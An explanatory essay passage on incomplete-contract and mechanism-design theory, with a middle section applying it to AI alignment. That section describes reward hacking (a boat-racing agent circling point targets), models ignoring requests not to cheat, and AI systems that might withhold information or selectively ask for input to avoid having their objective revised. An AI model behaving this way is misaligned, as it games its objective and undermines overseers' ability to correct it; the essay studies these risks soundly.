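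Control can also shift as circumstances change. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capital contracts often give investors more control if a company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give founders more control as performance improves. Similarly, a city could let its contractor choose the repair methods until too many repairs fail, and then choose them itself. This arrangement would give the contractor a reason to hide failures, so the city would need its own inspectors.

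### What open terms cost

Leaving terms open can cause resentment. Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that people judge their treatment by what the contract allowed, and that those who feel cheated "shade", meaning they cut corners in ways no court could punish.

Suppose a repair is worth $20,000 to the city and will cost the contractor either $10,000 or $16,000. Both sides will learn the cost before work starts, but they can't prove it to a court. With a fixed price of $10,000, the contractor does the repair only if the cost is low. If the city instead reserves the right to choose any price from $10,000 to $16,000 once the cost is known, the repair always goes ahead. But when the cost is low and the city pays $10,000, the contractor feels shortchanged by $6,000. Suppose it responds by cutting corners, which costs the city $3,000.

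| Contract | City's gain if cost is low | City's gain if cost is high | Average if high cost has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $10,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Flexible price | $7,000 | $4,000 | $6,400 |

The flexible contract is better only if the chance of a high cost is above about 43%.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested a similar choice with students who played buyers and sellers. Sellers shaded often under flexible contracts and rarely under fixed ones, even though shading cost them money, and buyers earned more from fixed contracts. Purely selfish sellers would never have shaded, and buyers would have lost nothing by choosing flexible contracts. In a later experiment, letting buyers offer a new contract when the cost turned out to be high made fixed contracts do better relative to flexible ones. This favours firm terms that both sides may renegotiate over terms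 that one side can fill in as it likes.

A designer can also limit what she leaves open. Hart and Moore found that fixing the price and letting one side choose the task can reduce shading, because the two sides then have less to argue about. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2024) suggest writing social norms such as fairness and integrity into the contract as guiding principles, which reduce shading in their model. In an earlier summary, Frydlinger and Hart (2023) list deals between Accenture and ISS and between Telia and Veolia among the approach's successes. A few successes are weak evidence without similar contracts for comparison, and Frydlinger and Hart call for more research, including experiments.

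A designer who can revise a rule is also tempted to undo commitments that help her. Frankel and Kartik's best rule, for example, works only if she doesn't refit it to the latest data. She could reduce the temptation by allowing revisions only for stated reasons, such as evidence of a new kind of harm.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the reward function used to train an AI system is an incomplete contract. Developers leave gaps for many of the same reasons as people who draft contracts. They can't think of every situation, some goals are too costly or too difficult to express, and sometimes they expect to learn more later. For example, OpenAI rewarded an AI player in a boat-racing game for points, and it circled targets that earned points and never finished the race.

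Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so they ask why incomplete contracts work as well as they do between people. Suppose a worker agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her for the damage, a court would probably agree, and other people would think badly of her. She may also feel guilty. Courts, customs and shared understanding add terms that neither side wrote down. A robot with the same reward per box has no incentive to avoid the vase.

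A standing rule against breaking things would not solve the problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what a community would condemn in each situation and assign negative value to that condemnation.

Language models have made the prediction part much easier since 2018, because they learn a lot about social norms from human writing. A human worker usually knows these norms and has a reason to care about them, but getting a model to act on what it knows is harder. On one task in METR's tests, for example, asking a model not to cheat made no difference.

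### When an incomplete objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), presented at a 2020 conference, contains a theorem about what happens when an AI system keeps optimising an objective that leaves something out. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes that the designer values and that compete for limited resources. The AI system's objective includes only some of these attributes.

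One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, so the true value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

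| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. After the middle stage, each gain reduces diversity and well-being by more than it is worth, but the score keeps rising.

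The theorem gives conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any level the designer names:

- More of any attribute is better for the designer but uses up resources, so cutting an omitted attribute leaves more for the others.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states with a true value of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded, for every u.
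- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, the floor of zero limits the damage.

To see why, suppose the system is in the state that scores highest on the objective among all feasible states with a true value of at least u. Any feasible state with a higher score must then have a true value below u. The system can always reach such a state by cutting an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources on a rewarded one. A system that keeps raising its score will therefore end up with a true value below u, whichever attributes the designer included.

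Periodic revision can prevent this. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer looks at the world at regular intervals and keeps the objective, changes it or switches the system off. At each check, she rewards the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until the middle stage. At that stage all four attributes matter equally and the true value is at its maximum of 20, so she should switch the system off.

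This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, meaning that it cuts diversity only as much as it must to gain revenue or engagement. Otherwise it might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check, and the designer's safest choice would be to switch the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and it must not interfere with her ability to revise the objective. In the model, the designer can also see the whole state of the world, including what she left out of the objective, whereas a real city might not check its river until the fish were dead.

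Revision can come too late even when the harm is minor, as with OpenAI's goblins. If the harm is permanent, the designer needs protection that works before she notices anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system keeps every attribute left out of its objective unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain. Combining this with regular revision eventually leads to the best possible state. But it is hard to make a system preserve things that nobody has listed, and a general limit on its impact would also prevent some useful changes. A city could more simply require approval before any step it could not reverse, such as using a new compound near water.

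Later work looks more closely at the system's capability and the likelihood of a bad outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe if given almost any fixed objective that judges it only by outcomes. They define a catastrophe as an outcome far worse than the designer could expect from a system that knows nothing about the world. For example, an untrained AI agent is unlikely to seriously damage an energy grid because it lacks the skill.

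Marklund and colleagues' argument depends on how much information the designer can supply. A reward function built from k bits of feedback can carry at most k bits of information about what she wants, and under their conditions a safe objective needs far more than she could provide. Their remedy is to limit the system's capabilities, and they prove that the right limit makes the system both safe and useful. Their result concerns fixed objectives, so it doesn't rule out achieving safety by revising the objective.

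*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives some reason to think that most incomplete objectives are less dangerous than the worst case. In its model, an objective can lead to catastrophe even when the allowed error is tiny, but the proof relies on an unnatural objective constructed to show this. The paper predicts that most natural objectives will match human values well if the allowed error is small. The danger in practice therefore depends on whether training tends to produce natural errors or unusual ones that a capable system could exploit.

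### Treating the written reward as evidence

An AI system could also allow for gaps in its objective before anyone revises it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a system should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted. Designers usually choose a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

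The method uses Bayes' rule. Let w be the written reward and r a possible true reward. The probability of r given w is proportional to

P(r) × P(w | r).

P(r) is how likely r seemed beforehand. P(w | r) is how likely a designer who wanted r was to write w. It is higher when w leads to behaviour that scores well under r in the situations she had in mind.

Suppose a city trains a road-repair robot on streets without storm drains and rewards it with one point per hole filled. The robot starts out considering two possibilities equally likely: the city doesn't care about drains, or sealing one is as bad as losing 20 points. Both fit the written reward equally well because the training streets had no drains to seal, so the probabilities stay at 50% each.

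The robot then reaches a street where it can fill ten holes by driving over a drain and sealing it, or eight by going around. Under the written reward, it would seal the drain. Once it allows for both possibilities, that route is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 points on average, so it would go around and earn 8. If the training streets had included drains, a designer who cared about them would almost certainly have noticed the problem and added a penalty, so the lack of one would be good evidence that drains didn't matter.

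In 2018, Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed making the method more interactive by having the system ask the designer to compare possible rewards. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Milli and Anca Dragan made it more general by treating written rewards, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices that reveal what a person wants.

These methods need a list of possible true rewards. The robot can be cautious about drains only if at least one reward on its list gives drains some weight. If none of them includes fish, the robot will treat the river as worthless, however uncertain it is about everything else.

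### Influence over the person who revises

Once an agent knows that someone can revise its objective, it may try to influence that person. If softer terms next year are worth $50,000 to a contractor, it could gain by spending less than that to persuade the city engineer to recommend them. It could also hide failed repairs until the contract comes up for renewal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar risk with AI, where a system that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the current one.

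Philippe Aghion and Tirole distinguish between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to decide in practice. A city that learns about its roads only from the contractor has little real authority. But if the city gathers enough information to overrule the contractor often, the contractor has less reason to look for better methods. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can therefore sometimes do better by staying uninformed. The city might leave everyday methods to the contractor and investigate only serious harm.

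A system that is unsure about its objective has some reason to accept correction, because a person's decision to intervene is evidence of what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest treating an AI system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of its alignment, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. They warn that a badly aligned system could ask often about decisions where it already agrees with people and never about those where it disagrees.

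Contracts between people sometimes leave gaps for a court or another third party to fill. Influencing either side is then less useful, though someone may still try to influence the third party. It also helps if the evidence comes from people or organizations with no stake in the contract, such as drivers or a river authority.

### Alignment as institutional design

Some recent proposals would give institutions a larger role in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of incomplete contracts to language models. They suggest filling the gaps in these contracts with social norms, economic methods for weighing different groups' interests, and rules modelled on law. One existing example is constitutional AI, in which developers write a short list of principles and the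 model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Another method is debate, in which models argue for competing answers and a human judge chooses between them.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building the institution into the AI system itself. Chai compares current training to a city with police but no property rights, where people behave well only because someone corrects them. In the proposed system, five parts responsible for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation would compete for computing resources. The links between them would penalise harmful behaviour. For example, the part responsible for rules could increase the penalty for unchecked exploration. People would still choose the parts, set their parameters and monitor the results. Chai aims to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable", and does not expect to prevent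 all of it.

The argument is conceptual and relies heavily on Chai's own earlier papers. Because the parts win resources through measured performance, a part could still gain resources and influence over the rest of the system by doing well on the measure without doing useful work.

Stanczak and colleagues think the comparison with contracts has limits. It implies an agreement between a developer and a model, but the norms that might fill the contract's gaps conflict and change, and many of the people affected are neither developers nor users. Stanczak and colleagues therefore want those people to help decide what the models should optimise, through public deliberation and repeated feedback. This would give more people a say over the objective, but it would not settle their disagreements. A city council of cyclists, hauliers and treasurers would still need a voting rule, and some members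 could gain by misreporting what they want.

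## Can a contract cover outcomes that nobody could describe in advance?

The case for control rights rests partly on the idea that people can't write a contract about something they can't describe. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, accepted that people often can't describe future events, but argued that this alone need not leave them worse off. A future event matters to people because of what they gain or lose from it, so they can write the contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details once they know them.

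Economists call this result the irrelevance theorem, because it implies that the difficulty of describing events doesn't affect how well the two sides can do. Maskin and Tirole were responding to a tension in earlier models. The road firm's contract didn't specify the asphalt mix, yet the firm could still work out that its paving machine wouldn't pay for itself. Maskin and Tirole thought that people who can make that kind of calculation usually know enough to write a better contract.

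### A contract written in numbers

Suppose a city hires a laboratory to develop a new road surface over the next two years. Nobody can describe the materials the lab will invent, but both sides expect three of them to be usable. They can forecast what each will be worth to the city and what it will cost the lab to make, and they use these numbers in place of descriptions.

| Number | Value to the city | Cost to the lab | Net benefit |
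|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The contract requires the lab to supply number 1. The price is the material's value plus its cost, minus $70,000. Here the price is also $70,000, so each side gains $30,000. If the two sides are unsure about the figures, they can list every table they consider possible and choose a number and a price for each.

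The pricing formula follows Maskin (2002), *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*. If the lab's extra research makes the material worth $10,000 more, the price rises by $10,000 and the lab gets the whole benefit. The city likewise gets the whole benefit if it helps to develop an ingredient that cuts the lab's cost by $5,000, because the price falls by $5,000. Both sides therefore have a reason to invest, whereas in the asphalt example every form of ownership discouraged one of them from investing.

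Two years later, the lab has invented a rubber asphalt, a resin and a cold mix. Someone now has to match the materials to the numbers, using what Maskin and Tirole call a "deciphering key". If the rubber asphalt is number 1, the lab should supply it for $70,000. But the lab would earn more by claiming that number 1 is the cold mix, which costs $10,000 to make. It would then gain $60,000, and the city would lose $50,000. A court can see which materials exist, but not what they are worth to the city or what they cost the lab.

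### How the procedure rewards honesty

The contract therefore includes a procedure for matching materials to numbers, based on work by John Moore and Rafael Repullo in 1988. The lab announces which materials it can make, what each is worth and costs, and which number each one has. If the city accepts the announcement, the lab supplies number 1 at the contract price. If the city challenges it, the lab immediately pays the city a fine of, say, $200,000. What happens next depends on the lie that the city alleges:

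- If the lab left out a material, or listed one it can't make, the city proves this to the court and no trade takes place.
- If the lab misstated its own costs, the city offers it a choice that reveals the true cost.
- If the lab misstated the city's values, the city gives the $200,000 to a third party and announces its own values. The lab can then test those with the same kind of choice.

Suppose the lab says the cold mix is number 1 and costs $40,000 to make. The city tells the lab either to supply the cold mix for nothing or to pay $20,000 to be released. A lab with a true cost of $40,000 would pay to be released. This lab can make the mix for $10,000, so it supplies it, which exposes the lie. The lab loses $210,000 in all, and the city gets the fine and some free cold mix.

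If the lab instead chooses as an honest lab would, the challenge fails and the city must pay a $400,000 fine to a third party. The two fines leave the city $200,000 worse off, which is more than any of the materials is worth. The city therefore has a reason to challenge lies and accept honest announcements. The lab can work this out, so it tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each side's plan is its best choice at every stage, including stages neither expects to reach. An honest lab depends on the city reasoning this way, because the lab doesn't get its $200,000 back if the city challenges it wrongly.

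In practice, the two sides could skip most of this procedure. Maskin and Tirole describe a shorter version in which the lab proposes one material at one price. The city either accepts or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Since both know how the full procedure would end, the lab proposes the rubber asphalt at about $70,000 and the city accepts.

### What the theorem requires

The two sides must be able to forecast their possible payoffs and the chance of each, and they must both know the true payoffs by the time they use the procedure. The court must be able to check whether the lab can make a given material. The parties must also be able to describe a fallback in advance, such as not trading.

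The theorem also covers only welfare-neutral contracts. Suppose two situations differ physically, but each side's preferences over the remaining options are the same in both once the options are renumbered. A welfare-neutral contract leaves each side equally well off in both situations. Procedures of this kind cannot do otherwise, because each side has the same reasons to make any given statement in both situations.

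Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker who makes a widget. If she works hard, the widget comes out blue and is more likely to be high quality. If she doesn't, it comes out red. Nobody cares about the colour itself. If the buyer and the worker could foresee the colours, the buyer could pay for any blue widget, whatever its quality, and she would never lose money through bad luck if she worked hard. If they can't foresee the colours, her pay has to depend on quality, and she bears that risk.

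This condition greatly limits how much the theorem can reduce gaming. Many measures that designers reward, such as the number of potholes filled last year, record finished work. Finished work often has no effect on what either side wants next, so neither side's choices can reveal the truth about it. Maskin and Tirole accept that the parties have to describe such measures in advance. They add that virtually all models in the incomplete-contracts literature meet their conditions, because those models concern goods that the two sides have yet to trade. The theorem is therefore a strong reply to that literature, but it does little to help a city learn how carefully a contractor packed a pothole.

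### What happens if the two sides can renegotiate

The procedure works only if both sides expect to pay the fines. Suppose the city's challenge fails and the city owes $400,000 to a third party. Both sides would rather keep that money, so they cancel the contract and split it equally, which gives the lab back the $200,000 it paid.

A lab that has lied now has much less to fear, because it can deliberately make a valid challenge fail by paying $20,000 to be released, and then recover its fine. The city can also profit from challenging an honest lab. It could tell the lab to supply the rubber asphalt for nothing or pay $41,000 to be released. An honest lab would supply the asphalt, since that costs only $40,000. The challenge would fail, but after the split the city would break even on the fines and have $100,000 worth of free asphalt.

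*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) shows how renegotiation can limit even a very simple contract. Suppose a company promises a researcher $80,000 for an invention worth $100,000 to it. Neither side can describe the invention in advance. Once it exists, the researcher describes it, and the company either accepts and pays or refuses and pays nothing. If a refusal is final, the company accepts. If the two can bargain after a refusal and would split the gain equally, the company refuses and then buys the invention for $50,000.

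Tirole proves that no contract can then credibly promise the researcher more than half the value, even if it includes third parties, because the company can always behave as if she had invented nothing useful. The company therefore can't motivate her to work harder by offering a larger share. She could get the same half without a contract by owning the patent and selling the invention.

### Why the number of possible goods matters

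Tirole's researcher invests in something that benefits the company. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, and Ilya Segal, in a separate paper that year, studied investments that mainly benefit the person who makes them. For such investments, a contract can help even if the parties can renegotiate, but only if it names the right good.

Suppose the lab can spend $7,000 on equipment that would save it $10,000 when it makes the material the city turns out to need. If the contract names that material at a fixed price, the lab keeps the whole saving. If the contract names a different material, the two sides renegotiate, switch to the right one and split the gain equally. The lab then keeps only half the saving. If there are n materials, each equally likely to be the right one, and the contract names one of them, the lab can expect to keep a share of

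1/2 + 1/(2n).

| Possible materials | Lab's expected share of the saving | Expected return on the equipment | Does the lab buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 75% | $7,500 | Yes |
| 3 | 67% | $6,667 | No |
| 10 | 55% | $5,500 | No |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | $5,005 | No |
| No contract | 50% | $5,000 | No |

With 1,000 possible materials, the contract is worth almost nothing to the lab. Letting one side choose the material later doesn't solve the problem. The lab could choose something cheap that the city can't use, then demand extra money for the right material. The city could choose something extremely expensive to make, then demand a discount for switching to the right one. With more materials to choose from, each side is more likely to find one that works as a threat.

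In the models of Segal and of Hart and Moore, as the number of possibilities grows, even the best contract ends up no better than no contract, and elaborate procedures with announcements and challenges don't help. Ownership then matters again, because it affects what each side can do if bargaining fails.

### Can the two sides bind themselves?

Maskin and Tirole doubted that rational people would have to accept renegotiation. The two sides could register their contract publicly and carry out the procedure in front of an arbitrator. They could also include a clause letting either side collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract between them. Each side would then have a reason to report any secret deal, so neither would want to sign one.

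Hart pointed out that the two sides might get around this by trading through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole replied that the contract could also ban trades with outsiders, but only after someone had been dishonest, so that ordinary business could continue. The ban makes the contract harder to enforce, because a court would have to work out which of a company's many deals were attempts to avoid a fine.

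Tirole sets out the disagreement as an imaginary debate. A sceptic says that a court would allow a new deal because it benefits both sides. The opponent replies that courts send people to prison even though this is wasteful once the crime has happened, so they can stick to a wasteful rule when they have a reason to. But a court can find out about a burglary without the burglar's cooperation, while it would seldom hear about a private settlement that suited everyone involved. Maskin and Tirole themselves acknowledge that renegotiation is pervasive in practice.

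Their other reply allows renegotiation but assumes people dislike risk. After a failed challenge, the city and the lab toss a coin and the loser pays the winner $1 million, which replaces the city's payment to a third party. The toss is worth nothing on average, so a lab that doesn't mind risk has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A city that strongly dislikes risk would still want to avoid the toss, so it wouldn't challenge an honest lab. The two sides could agree to cancel the toss before it happens, but the lab would demand a share of what the city would pay to escape it, so a false challenge still leaves the city worse off if the stakes are high enough.

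The theorem behind this reply assumes no limit on what each side can pay. Maskin and Tirole suspect that small stakes and a slight dislike of risk would be enough, but they did not prove it. A small lab might go bankrupt before it could pay $1 million, while a large city might hardly mind the risk. Hart also suggested that someone facing the toss could buy insurance against it. Maskin and Tirole answered that the two sides could keep the details of the randomising device secret from insurers. The reply works as an answer to Segal and to Hart and Moore, whose models assume that people don't mind risk, but it is much less convincing as advice to a city, because few officials could defend a million-dollar coin toss to the public.

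### Small doubts about what the other side knows

Even if nobody can renegotiate, the procedure assumes that both sides know the true payoffs and know that the other side knows them. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studies what happens if the two sides are slightly less certain. It uses Hart and Moore's example of a good that is worth either $14 or $10 to a buyer, where the aim is to make him pay its true value.

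The buyer announces a value. If he says $14, he pays $14. If he says $10 and the seller doesn't challenge him, he pays $10. If she does challenge him, he pays a fine of $9 and can then buy the good for $6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the fine and the $6. If he refuses, she also pays $9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose both know the good is worth $14, but the buyer says $10. If the seller challenges him, he will buy the good, because a gain of $8 is better than a 50% chance of getting something worth $14. The seller therefore earns $15 by challenging, compared with $10 if she doesn't. The buyer ends up losing $1, whereas he would have broken even by telling the truth. If the good is really worth $10, an honest buyer who was challenged would refuse to buy, because a 50% chance of getting something worth $10 is better than a gain of $4. The seller would then lose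 money, so she doesn't challenge him.

Now suppose the two values are equally likely, and the seller's information about the good is wrong about once in 100 cases and the buyer's about once in 10,000. If buyers always reported honestly, a seller whose information points to $14 but who hears the buyer say $10 would conclude that the mistake is probably hers. She would be about 99.5% sure that the good is worth $10, so she wouldn't challenge him. But a buyer whose information points to $14 can predict this, so he would say $10 and save $4. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. Making mistakes rarer in the same pattern doesn't help, because the seller becomes even surer that the mistake is hers.

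Aghion and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Under Maskin's condition, a goal can drop an outcome only if that outcome has fallen in someone's ranking. If a goal doesn't meet this condition, any step-by-step procedure that achieves it under perfect information has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts. Charging the buyer the true value fails the condition. When the value rises from $10 to $14, a sale at $10 doesn't fall in either side's ranking, but the goal replaces it with a sale at $14. According to Aghion and colleagues, most of the goals in contract theory fail the condition too. They argue that owning an asset can help when one side knows more than the other, because it gives the owner an alternative to the deal.

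*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, points out that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only doubts consistent with this. This restriction might make some procedures work, but it doesn't restore honest reporting in the example. Even a buyer who was certain of his own value would have the same reason to lie, because the seller would still trust his announcement more than her own information.

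### How people behave in these procedures

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a procedure of this kind in a laboratory. Buyers and sellers knew exactly what the good was worth in one setting and were slightly uncertain about its value in the other. A substantial number of buyers lied even when everyone knew the exact value. Many of them believed that lying would earn them more money, and a large share of the lies came from people who doubted that their trading partners would act rationally. Lies were significantly more common and more persistent when the value was slightly uncertain.

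The $14 example shows how such doubts can make lying look sensible. An honest buyer gains nothing, while a liar gains $4 if the seller lets the lie pass and loses $1 if she challenges it, so the buyer should lie if he thinks the chance that she will let it pass is more than one in five. The seller also takes a risk by challenging. If the good is worth $14 to her when she keeps it, and the buyer refuses to buy after her challenge, she loses $2 on average instead of gaining $15. She should challenge a lie only if she is at least 71% sure that he will then buy.

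Spite makes the seller's position worse. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that large fines led people to retaliate against those who had challenged them legitimately. In the example, a liar who has just paid a $9 fine can refuse to buy the good. Refusing costs him $1 and costs the seller $17, so even a mild wish for revenge is enough to make him do it. A seller who expects this will let some lies go unchallenged, which gives buyers more reason to lie.

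Fehr and colleagues extended the theory to include people's wish to repay kindness and unkindness, and it then explained the behaviour they had observed. They used the extended theory to design a new procedure, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficient trade. A designer can therefore allow for spite once she knows about it, but she would need to test a procedure on the kind of people who will use it. A designer who trusts the original theory has no reason to keep the fines small, because it predicts that nobody will pay them.

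### Payoffs that nobody foresaw

Maskin and Tirole used their procedures to work out what fully rational people could achieve, and did not recommend them for practical use. They concluded that economists would need a theory of limited rationality to explain why real contracts are so simple. Still, their result means that a city's inability to describe future materials is not enough reason to leave them out of a contract. If the city can put a value on a successful material, it can agree on a price now and let the lab propose a material later, while keeping the right to refuse it. It should be more cautious about relying on large fines or a promise never to renegotiate.

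The theorem covers some harms that nobody can describe in advance. Suppose the city thinks there is a 5% chance that material number 1 will cost it $500,000 for a reason it can't yet imagine. It can add a table with that loss and specify that the lab must supply number 2 if this table turns out to be right. The two sides don't have to know what the harm will be, as long as they have allowed for its size and will recognise it before they choose a material.

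If nobody has allowed for a loss like the dead fish, the theorem doesn't cover it, because none of the tables would include it. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast even their own payoffs. If the fish die a year after the city accepts the material, the lab may have reported every payoff honestly as both sides understood it, and the city would have had no lie to challenge. The people who fish in the river didn't sign the contract, so their losses wouldn't appear in the tables unless the city had chosen to count them.

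## Can participants be paid to reveal outcomes the designer never thought of?

A city can't write a contract about a danger it has never considered, even a contract stated in gains and losses. But one of the firms bidding for the work may know about it. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) gives the example of a building site near a railway station, where digging may turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War, which would delay the work. An experienced builder knows this, but the buyer has never thought of it.

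An uncertain buyer could ask each builder how likely a bomb was and what it would cost to deal with, and she could draw conclusions from a builder's silence. An unaware buyer doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so she can't infer anything from silence. Making her aware is also different from giving her information. The statement that the builders may or may not find a bomb is true whatever is in the ground, so it contains no information, but hearing it would change what she asks next.

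### Why an ordinary auction fails

Suppose the city sells a paving machine in a second-price auction. Firm A knows that the machine can also lay a new rubber mix, and values the machine at $20,000. Firm B has never heard of the mix and values the machine at $10,000, but would value it at $30,000 if it knew about the mix. The figures are proportional to those in Pram and Schipper's example.

Both firms bid honestly, so A wins, pays $10,000 and gains $10,000. If A had mentioned the rubber mix, B would have won at a price of $20,000 and A would have gained nothing. A therefore keeps quiet, and the machine goes to the firm that has less use for it. The auction gives B no reason to lie about its value, but B bids without knowing about the rubber mix. Other VCG mechanisms, which charge each participant for the harm it does to the others, have the same problem.

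The designer can't say in advance what will follow from reports about things she has never heard of. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, point out that she can still promise that the result will have a certain property. For example, the city can promise to choose whichever outcome has the highest total value, given everything that has been revealed by the end. A court could check afterwards whether the city had kept this promise.

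### How the mechanism works

Pram and Schipper's mechanism lets participants revise their reports after learning what the others have thought of:

1. Each participant reports everything it knows of that affects its own value or cost, with figures.
2. A mediator combines the items from all the reports and sends the full list to everyone.
3. Each participant adds figures for any items it had left out. It can't change figures it has already given, but it can add new items.
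4. The mediator and the participants repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody has anything to add.
5. The mediator chooses the outcome with the highest total value and works out the payments.

If everyone is honest, this takes three rounds, and in the last one the participants only confirm their reports.

The payments are VCG payments based on the final reports, plus a reward for raising awareness. The reward goes to a participant who reports everything on the final list before anyone else does. It covers the most this participant could have gained by hiding some of what they knew. The other participants share the cost equally, so the reward needs no outside money.

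In the paving machine example, if A mentions the rubber mix, B wins the machine, pays the city $20,000 and pays A a $10,000 reward. A gains $10,000 whether or not it mentions the mix, so it has no reason to keep quiet.

Pram and Schipper prove that every participant's best strategy at each stage, as far as that participant can foresee, is to report fully and honestly, whatever the others do. The mechanism then reaches the best outcome given everything that any of them knew. Earlier work had shown that this is generally impossible when one person's information affects another's value. It is possible here because people can hide what they are aware of but can't describe something they have never conceived of. They can therefore lie only by leaving things out, and a large enough reward for the fullest report removes the temptation to do so.

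A participant might still pad its report with trivia to be the first to reach the final list. Pram and Schipper suggest modifying the mechanism to ignore irrelevant items when calculating the reward.

### A procurement auction

Many specialists think auctions are unsuitable for complex projects because auctions discourage buyers and sellers from sharing expertise. According to Pram and Schipper, three US government agencies recently proposed banning reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, for complex design and construction services. Pram and Schipper instead propose combining a reverse auction with the kind of exchange that usually happens in negotiations. The firm with the lowest final cost wins and is paid the second-lowest final cost. The buyer also pays any reward for raising awareness.

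Suppose two firms bid to lay foundations near the station, and the work is worth $100,000 to the city. Firm A knows about the bomb risk but hasn't thought of groundwater, while firm B has thought of groundwater but not bombs. The costs below, in thousands of dollars, come from Pram and Schipper's example, with names added for the items.

| Item | A's first report | B's first report | A's final report | B's final report |
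|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb survey | 23 | – | 23 | 19 |
| Digging | 41 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| Pumping out groundwater | – | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 80 | 86 |

In an ordinary second-price auction, A would win at $67,000 and then discover that the job cost $80,000. Under Pram and Schipper's rules, A wins at $86,000 and earns $6,000. Neither firm receives a reward, because neither listed all three items before the other.

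In this case a firm has its own reason to mention an extra cost, since a rival that doesn't know about it will bid too low. The reward matters when speaking up would help a rival. Suppose A knows that the builders could use a disused railway siding to remove soil. A's cost would stay at $80,000, but B's would fall from $90,000 to $70,000. If A says nothing, it wins at $90,000 and earns $10,000. If A mentions the siding, B wins at $80,000 and the city pays A a reward of $10,000. The city pays $90,000 in both cases, but the work now costs $10,000 less to do, and B keeps that saving as profit.

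This calculation assumes that the city knows what each firm's costs would have been. Usually it knows only a range, and it has to base the reward on the largest profit that silence could have brought. If the firm might lose the auction once everything is known, the reward for a final list L is the highest value of

R(K) + G(K)

over every shorter list K that the firm could have pretended was complete. R(K) is the reward for that shorter list, and G(K) is the largest profit the firm could have made from the auction if nobody had mentioned anything else. For the shortest list, R is zero.

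If each firm's cost without the siding could have been anything from $60,000 to $100,000, the reward is $40,000. The city then pays $120,000 in total for work worth $100,000 to it. Pram and Schipper prove that no bidder will lose money, but they don't prove the same for the buyer. If A knew about a further item and the range of costs stayed the same, its reward would rise to $80,000, because by hiding only that item it could collect $40,000 for the siding and perhaps win the auction too. The city could cap the reward, but firms might then keep valuable secrets to themselves.

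### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that participants can pay money and that, once the list is complete, each immediately knows its value or cost. In practice, a firm that has just heard about the bomb risk might need weeks and a survey to put a price on it.

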